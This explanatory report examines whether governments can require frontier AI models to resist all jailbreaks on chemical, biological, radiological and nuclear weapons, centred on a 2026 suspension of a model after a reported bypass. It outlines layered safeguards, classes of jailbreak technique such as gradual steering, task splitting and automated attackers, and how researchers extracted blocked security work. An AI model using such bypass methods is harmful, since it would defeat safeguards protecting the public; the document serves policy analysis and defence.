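# Government-mandated jailbreak resistance for frontier AI models: can weapons-of-mass-destruction information be blocked for good?

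## How models refuse weapons questions, and how refusals are bypassed

Jailbreak resistance is how consistently an AI model refuses harmful requests when people try to trick it into answering. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A government could make it a condition of public access, so that if someone found a way past the refusals, the model would stay offline until the developer fixed the bypass. The United States came close to such a rule in June 2026, when an export-control order led the developer Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 over a reported bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), however, that bypass exposed software vulnerabilities and had nothing to do with weapons. Whether any developer could meet the condition depends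 on what a refusal is and what it takes to get past one.

### Knowledge and refusal

A large language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists publicly available material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. A model that learns enough chemistry and biology from this text to help with a new medicine also learns much that a weapon-maker would want, even if nobody deliberately included it.

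The facts a model has stored are probably the smaller part of the danger. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, points out that much of the written information is already online, and that would-be attackers have mostly lacked the practical skill to use it. A capable model may be able to explain why a user's experiment failed, which a paper cannot do. Anthropic's assessment of the model behind Fable 5.1 is consistent with this. The company thinks, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

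*Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods can double as tools of censorship, divides control over a model into three stages: choosing the training data, tuning the model's behaviour afterwards, and adding guardrails while it runs. Filtering weapons information out of the training data leaves the model without that knowledge, so it cannot reveal it unless someone supplies it later. But filtering requires training again from scratch, which is slow and very expensive, so it is not a quick fix for a model already on sale. Deleting knowledge from a finished model is less reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists durable removal as an open research problem for openly released models, along with tests that nobody can easily train the knowledge back in.

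Refusal is a behaviour added on top of a model's knowledge. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and the restricted-access Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5.1 blocks biology tasks that Mythos 5.1 will do for vetted scientists, so the difference must lie in the safeguards around the model. A "helpful-only" version with no safeguards also exists during training.

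Inside the model, declining to answer also seems to be partly separate from the reason for declining. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals made because the model does not know the answer with refusals made because an answer would be unsafe. It found a shared commitment to refuse, which then takes a different form for each type. The study used single questions and models whose internals could be inspected, so the result may not carry over to Fable 5 or its rivals. Still, it is a reason not to treat a refusal as evidence that the model lacks the information.

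Refusing also requires some grasp of the user's intent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that specialised biological models, which work on biological data rather than conversation, do not represent intent and cannot refuse. Safety therefore has to depend mostly on controls outside the model.

### The path of a request

A refusal safeguard is any measure, trained into a model or placed around it, that stops the deployed model from giving a harmful answer. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists monitoring, access control, data filtering, training and pre-release evaluation among current practices. Developers combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. To see how they work together, suppose a student asks Fable 5 how laboratories grow a virus for a live vaccine. The question is legitimate but awkward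 to handle, because making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

The first consideration is the user's account, though developers usually know little about an ordinary user. In June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way even to check nationality in real time. Developers can still sort users roughly. Anthropic gives vetted life scientists looser biology safeguards. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI has trained its model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The student has no special status and gets the default treatment.

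Next, an input classifier, a smaller AI system that judges whether a request is harmful, checks the question. Similar classifiers check answers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company writes rules separating allowed from safeguarded content, then trains the classifier on examples built from those rules. Virology is safeguarded because it has both good and bad uses, so the classifier flags the question and the system passes it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Users encounter many false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked.

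Fable 5's involvement with the student's question ends there. If the classifier had let the question through, the next safeguard would have been the model's own training to decline dangerous requests. The model can use the whole conversation as context for a refusal. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests measure only this trained refusal, with the production safeguards switched off.

An output classifier then checks what the model writes. This catches cases where the question looks innocent and the answer does not.

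In the last layer, staff and automated systems review logs for patterns of misuse that no single conversation would reveal. The developer can then suspend an account, but the user may already have read the answer. This review also depends on logs that may not always exist. In September 2026, Anthropic said that eligible business customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new system, which stores the data in the customer's own cloud, was ready.

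The case for stacking layers is partly arithmetic. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and missed independently, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But the misses are probably not independent, because the input classifier and the model process the same text, and a disguise that fools one is more likely to fool the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and adds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. Outsiders often cannot tell which layers a product has.

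### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its refusal safeguards. Developers roughly agree on this, but their fuller definitions differ. OpenAI's covers prompts designed to get round the model's refusal training, which is one layer of several. Anthropic has used a narrower definition. After a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 discussing chemistry and explosives, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help towards something like a biological weapon. Klempner, however, writes that Fable 5 was jailbroken within two days of launch, over requests about explosives and dangerous chemistry. Anyone drafting an order to close every jailbreak would have to choose between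 these definitions, and the choice could determine whether a model is in breach.

Jailbreaks also differ in breadth, from narrow ones that unlock one specific behaviour and little else to universal ones, which use a single technique to unlock a whole class of forbidden answers. Anthropic also distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which release only material that was blocked as a safety margin and was very unlikely to be harmful.

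The concern about universal jailbreaks rests on an assumption about how someone would use a model to build a weapon. In its May 2025 report on the protections it applies to models that might help with CBRN weapons, Anthropic assumed that such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A narrow jailbreak would give the attacker only one of those answers, while a universal jailbreak would keep working for the whole project. This assumption seems right for a novice, but it is weaker for a trained scientist who is stuck on a single step and needs a single answer. Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity, which seems less reassuring for trained scientists than for novices.

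Attackers can bypass refusals in a few broad ways. They can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research, or steer a long conversation gradually, with each message going only slightly further than the last. They can also split a task into parts that look innocent separately and combine the answers elsewhere. Or they can automate the search by having one AI system try variations on another until something works.

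Automation lets an attacker keep trying with little effort. OpenAI runs automated attackers of this sort against its own models, and counts a model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the model withstands all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that withstands 99.9% of attempts would get through a thousand of them only about 37% of the time. The formula is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent: an attacker learns from failures and may also have their account suspended. But it does show why a model with a high refusal rate can still be jailbroken.

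Some bypasses require neither automated tools nor expertise. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four platforms initially denied requests, removed answers or suspended accounts, but that testers got round these safeguards with common techniques and obtained a feasible attack plan from each platform in under 12 hours. The plans involved conventional explosives and attacks on the power grid, and the underlying information was not new, so the tests show how refusals can be bypassed but not how well the stricter CBRN safeguards would have held. Klempner's employer, the AI safety company Alice, did test CBRN topics in February 2026, using only conversation and persuasion, and its subject experts judged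 some of the answers both unsafe and usable. This evidence is more relevant, but Klempner describes selected conversations and gives no failure rate, and Alice has a commercial interest in trust and safety.

### Why CBRN weapons are singled out

Models refuse many kinds of requests, from fraud to malware, but CBRN weapons get special treatment, first of all because one successful attack could kill a great many people. Klempner argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive. If so, a tool that supplies capability removes the main constraint. Not all of the relevant attackers are amateurs. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes.

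The harm is also hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, whereas a software company can often patch a flaw after the first attack.

Security staff look for software vulnerabilities every day, and a model that refuses to help them leaves systems less safe. By contrast, hardly anyone has a legitimate use for the most dangerous details of a weapon. A developer could in principle block those details with little harm to legitimate users, but in practice the blocks also obstruct work on related subjects. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and Anthropic conceded in August 2026 that its blocks on virology, toxicology and molecular design still made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

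Model refusals matter more for some of the four classes of weapon than for others. Nuclear and radiological weapons need scarce, guarded materials that no chatbot can provide, and the capability thresholds in Anthropic's system card cover chemical and biological risks. Even for biological weapons, refusals are one barrier among several. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, stresses society-wide measures as a complement to technical safeguards. The Singapore Consensus gives screening of commercial DNA orders as one example of such measures.

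### The mandate and its three readings

In its simplest form, the mandate bars a developer from restoring public access to a model until the developer has closed every known way to bypass the model's refusals on CBRN weapons. Officials and developers have described this condition, the pass mark, in ways that amount to three different rules.

The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* raised the possibility that Washington wanted "unhackable" models in June 2026. A model is unhackable only if no prompt can bypass its refusals, including prompts that use techniques nobody has invented yet. A single bypass would disprove the claim that a model is unhackable, and no amount of testing can confirm it. Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model.

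**No known bypass remains.** Under this standard, the developer keeps a list of known bypasses, and a tester can retry each one. OpenAI similarly checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. According to Gadget Review, which cites reporting by the Washington Examiner, the White House's position is that Anthropic should test its own models, patch jailbreaks and report what it finds, which is close to this standard. The rule would have to specify whose knowledge counts, since a developer that searches less will have a shorter list. It would also have to define when a bypass counts as closed, since Anthropic's repair in June blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but not all.

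**No serious bypass remains.** This version allows small failures, so it needs a scale to tell them from large ones. Anthropic has published an early draft of such a scale, developed with industry partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. The draft grew out of cybersecurity, so a CBRN version would need its own definition of "serious". In September 2026 Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that covers only the serious bypasses people have looked for.

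A model with no bypass at all would satisfy all three rules, but a model with a bypass can pass one of the other two rules and fail the other. If a known trick gets a model to recite harmless textbook chemistry that its safety margin would normally block, the model fails the "no known bypass" rule but passes the "no serious bypass" rule. A model with an undiscovered universal jailbreak passes the "no known bypass" rule but fails the "no serious bypass" rule, and neither the developer nor the regulator would know until somebody found the jailbreak.

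## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

The Fable 5 suspension lasted less than three weeks, and in that time people in and around the US government gave several incompatible descriptions of the standard the model had to meet. A bypass of the model's cybersecurity safeguards triggered the suspension, so the case applies to CBRN weapons only by analogy. It is still the closest precedent, because the government had never before forced a frontier model off the market and because the public record shows both what officials said they wanted and what they accepted.

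### Release and the Amazon report

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend their own systems. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers meant to block that kind of cybersecurity work.

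According to accounts from Anthropic's side, officials knew about the release in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times and met no objection. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. The launch documents also disclosed that the safeguards could be bypassed. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, Anthropic reported in them that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

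Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and one of the first Glasswing partners, tested Fable 5 in the week of its launch and wrote up a way past its safeguards. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability-disclosure specialist, who gave the fullest public description of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Anthropic model, open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but repaired it when asked, and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs.

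Anthropic describes the result a little differently, saying that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one. The two accounts probably describe the same thing, since a script that tests a repair often runs the attack the repair is supposed to stop.

### The order of 12 June

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found. The government learned of the finding almost by accident, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models were a concern, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the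 next morning.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. Anthropic left the models up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

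The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" (News Times, 2026) or providing it to any foreign person anywhere. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign customers living there and Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Reuters, which saw a copy, the stated reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a bypass.

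This was formally a licensing rule about foreigners, but it became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model. Lutnick seems to have intended this. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night when he realised the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

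The government moved quickly partly because few people had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Neither Reuters nor the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) mentions any technical condition in the letter that Anthropic could meet to have the order lifted. Anthropic had to learn the standard it had to meet from conversations, while everyone else had to rely on social media and the press.

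### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, not as a first-hand account. According to his post, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, he declined, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks argued that the bypass had to be serious because it let people operate Mythos, which Anthropic itself had lobbied to have regulated as a cyberweapon.

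Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the results ordinary. It later tested this claim by giving the same material to other models. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had obtained routine defensive work that the safeguards block as a safety margin, and had not reached anything that only a Mythos-class model can do.

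Moussouris would not call it a bypass. She argues that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at security work. She has some claim to independence, since she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose to show her the report. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, also reviewed the research and saw "some valid findings" but nothing unique enough to justify the government's reaction, according to TechSpot (2026).

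More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Moussouris said the colleagues who signed with her had not yet read the Amazon report. The letter is therefore good evidence that the profession disliked the order, but weak evidence about how serious the bypass was.

Anthropic has the better case on what the Amazon researchers actually demonstrated. It named the models it compared, so others could repeat the test, and two outside specialists who saw the research broadly agreed with it. But the comparison covers only the outputs the researchers happened to obtain, and a patient attacker using the same approach might have got more. Sacks's claim about what the bypass opened up goes further than the report seems to support, but rerunning the report's examples could not refute it. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests.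 A result showing that Fable 5 could do something weaker models could not would settle the argument in the administration's favour, but no official has described one in any of these accounts. CNAS still called the severity contested on 26 June.

The two sides disagree less about whether Anthropic "refused". Officials wanted the model withdrawn, and Anthropic kept it running because it thought the problem was minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials objected mainly to this attitude, and that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. If the Anthropic source is right about the 90 minutes, the company could not realistically have fixed the flaw that afternoon, so it had to choose between switching off a product with hundreds of millions of users over a finding it considered trivial and waiting for the letter.

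The comparison with weaker models also raises the awkward question of why the government took no action against any of them. An administration official said that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the bar Mythos had set. This reasoning has some merit, because a weak safeguard matters more when the model has more dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a similar point, that if Fable's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the resulting risks could be large enough to prompt intervention in any other technology. But this reasoning applies only if the jailbreak unlocks those dangerous capabilities, and the Amazon examples apparently did not.

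### The NSA, China and the missing weapons question

The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Its unease concerned Mythos. The government had approved access to Mythos for 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

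Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a single unnamed source who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. If the suspicion played a part, it would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer guardrails and was available only to chosen partners. It would also mean that improving Fable 5's refusals could not have fully resolved the government's concern.

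It is much less clear what the NSA found when it examined Fable 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers and Amazon executives had raised concerns about jailbreaks, but gives no details. TechSpot carried a report that Mythos had cracked classified NSA systems. Even if accurate, that report is some evidence of the underlying model's power, but it doesn't show how easily a member of the public could access that power through Fable 5.

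Chemistry and biology do not appear in any of these accounts of the government's reasons. The letter, as Reuters describes it, is about foreign military intelligence, and Sacks, Amazon's researchers and Anthropic all discuss software. The jailbreak on chemistry and explosives that Klempner describes would have come before the order, but nobody in these reports connects the two. Officials may have worried privately about weapons, but there is no public sign that this influenced the decision.

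A CBRN case could follow much of the same course, with a rival or partner finding a bypass and calling someone senior, and the model going offline while agencies examine the repair. But the argument over severity would go differently. Anthropic was able to defend itself by testing whether weaker models produced the same exploit from the same code, because anyone with a computer can check whether an exploit works. Checking whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen works is slow, dangerous and often illegal. Moussouris was also able to read the Amazon report and describe it in a blog post two days later. A developer could not show a report full of dangerous biology to an outside expert so casually, and the expert could not explain in public why it was harmless, so the public would probably have to trust a few people with security clearances.

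Moussouris's best argument was that defenders make exactly this kind of request every day. The developer could use that defence for a bypass that released blocked virology coursework, but not for one that released the details of a weapon, so its position would be weaker in that respect.

### What officials said would bring the model back

Sacks wrote on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that the issue "should be easily resolved". This first condition was a narrow form of the "no known bypass" rule, since it covered only one bypass.

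The condition sounded much harder to meet four days later, when WIRED reported on 17 June that officials would let Fable 5 return only if nobody could circumvent its guardrails. Herrera and Nolan, writing the next day, also cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails that "can't be bypassed". They add that many AI security experts think every current model is open to some form of jailbreaking and know of no technical fix.

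A third version had little to do with technology. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an Axios report that cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking. The source suggested that if perfect jailbreak resistance proved impossible, the solution might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

How much weight the strict version deserves is unclear. It became public through press reports, and it appears in neither of the letters that later eased the controls, according to journalists who saw them. It may have been an opening position, or a loose summary of a demand for stronger safeguards. By 18 June, the two sides were already discussing a deal that included a joint framework for judging when future jailbreaks posed a serious danger, according to a Politico report that Herrera and Nolan cite. They would not have needed that framework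 if they had expected the guardrails to be impossible to bypass.

### The terms on which it returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to prove that it had already resolved everything and was only fine-tuning. The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), told Anthropic that its changes were not good enough. The company made further fixes, and agency heads gradually approved them.

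Anthropic's chronology omits this rejection. In it, Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are compatible if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this gap closed. Neither account states what test the first fixes failed or what result would have been enough, so another developer could not use the case to learn what standard applied.

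Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter changed nothing for Fable 5 and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved users at any time.

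The version with fewer safeguards returned first. That order makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, since it could check a list of institutions but not the whole public. It is harder to explain if the dispute was purely about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. For CBRN, a regulator could similarly restore a model to vetted laboratories only, without first deciding whether its refusals were good enough.

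Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a second letter on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. The letter bases the decision on a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and tell it about any malicious activity.

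The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier that blocks nearly all uses of the technique in the Amazon report but causes more false positives in ordinary coding. Moussouris had said that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The technique can in fact be blocked in most cases, but she was right that blocking it would interfere with legitimate work.

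Anthropic also published four commitments of its own on 30 June, which go into more detail than the undertakings that Reuters reported:

1. Give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic staff will work beside the testers.
2. Investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. The government will also see Anthropic's threat reports before publication.
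3. Set up teams to work on shared research priorities, and provide computing power for government testing.
4. Work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Most of these terms concern Anthropic's conduct. Neither the commitments nor the reported undertakings set how many attempts Fable 5 must withstand, or for how long, and a promise to report significant jailbreaks implies that some will occur. The terms therefore required far less than guardrails that nobody can bypass. They were closest to what Sacks had asked for on the first weekend, a patch for the reported flaw, but they added continuing supervision. Anthropic says the little that still gets past the patch is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

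In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. A new jailbreak could presumably count as a change in circumstances, but the reported terms do not specify how serious it would have to be. In practice, much may depend on how officials feel about the company. When Axios asked the commerce secretary in September whether he trusted Amodei, he replied that the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

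## Deciding which answers must be blocked

An order to close every bypass depends on a list of forbidden answers, but the public record of the June dispute doesn't contain one. Somebody would have to write it, and the line between permitted and forbidden answers would be different for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### How the four classes differ

Nuclear weapons are the easiest case because US law already defines which information is secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information on designing atomic weapons, and on producing their fissile material, secret from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government declassifies it. Hardly any civilian work depends on weapon design, so a developer can block questions about it and still answer questions about reactors or medical isotopes. But most of a developer's staff lack the clearance to read what they are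 supposed to block, and a regulator could not publish a full list of what to block. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with a US agency.

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and making one depends more on obtaining the material than on knowledge. Hospitals and industrial inspectors use strong radioactive sources, and radiation-safety courses teach the basic science. Blocking that science would mostly obstruct emergency planners. A list of blocked answers for these weapons would have to focus on help with stealing or illegally buying a source.

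Some chemicals that can be used as weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. Water companies disinfect with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines a weapon partly by purpose, and exempts a toxic chemical if it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. An inspector can check the quantity in a factory, but a chatbot usually has only the user's word about the purpose. It also isn't clear that chemistry is a smaller risk than biology. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before its June release, expert chemists rated its help at or near specialist level, above the median rating from biologists.

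Biology is the hardest class. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that governments can restrain nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, whereas biological threats start from naturally abundant material and common equipment. That leaves skill as one of the main barriers, and people who develop vaccines and medicines need much the same skill. For example, Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that its Mythos-class models, without special training for the task, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The company presented the result both as good news for medicine and as a reason for stricter blocking.

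### Four tests for drawing the line

The simplest way to decide which answers to block is by topic. For years Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5 it switched to diverting most requests about biology and chemistry, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and the models had become better at real scientific work. In August it narrowed the block to let through questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. A topic rule is easy to audit, since a regulator can send a few hundred virology questions and count the refusals, but it also blocks many people who mean no harm.

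A developer could instead allow a topic in general terms and block the specifics. It could rate each answer on a scale that Anthropic already uses for whole attack scenarios. The scale runs from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) through 2 (specific information that saves an expert meaningful time) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). But it is hard to get raters to agree. In the September tests of Mythos 5.1, two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0.

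Judging answers one at a time also misses gradual steering. Klempner describes a 54-page conversation in which a model ended up helping with every stage from acquiring dangerous biological material to using it. Klempner thinks the test should be whether a legitimate user would have any reason to follow the path of the whole conversation. This test is probably right, but it is much harder to write into an order than a list of facts.

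Under an uplift test, the developer blocks only answers that add to a person's ability to cause harm. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic compared the model with other sources of information, such as search engines. In its dispute with the government, it compared Fable 5 with weaker AI models. The second comparison is more lenient, and it becomes more so over time because every new release by a rival raises the level of help available elsewhere. If all developers used it, each could justify its own model's answers by pointing to what the others' models provide.

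Anthropic's own system contains a version of the weaker-model test, since Fable 5 passes blocked biology requests to the less capable Opus 5. But Anthropic treats Opus 5, too, as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, so the system also depends on separate classifiers that block clearly harmful requests on all the company's recent frontier models. An order would have to specify whether it protects these classifiers, the broader block on Fable 5, or both. A trick that gets Fable 5 to answer a question Opus 5 would have answered bypasses the broader block, but it may give the user very little.

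The last test is who is asking. Anthropic set up a biology access programme with the US government, and Klempner favours tiered access partly because people behave differently when they think someone knows who they are. Checking identity spares developers some impossible judgements about content. It works less well against a trained insider with a legitimate job, and it shuts out legitimate users the developer has not yet vetted. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

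### Trials with novices

Of the four tests, researchers have tried hardest to measure uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to work in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants had no teacher or protocol, and the staff who scored their samples did not know which group had produced them.

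Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five (6.6%) without. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, errors that a novice could not easily spot.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More people with models than without reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. It was also less sensitive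 than planned, because so few people finished. Experts and practised forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

Romero-Severson and colleagues had earlier run a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Five people per group is too few to establish much, and experts helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for the results after a second attempt. They report that one more person in the control group succeeded, which makes two, but give the total as three.

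Models made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the most demanding. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat the experts on three of the four sets with an expert benchmark. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, adds that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with models were still wrong most of the time.

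The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so people may get more out of the same models as they learn how to question them. Within a year or two, the results of a trial with beginners could therefore understate the risk.

### Developers' own trials

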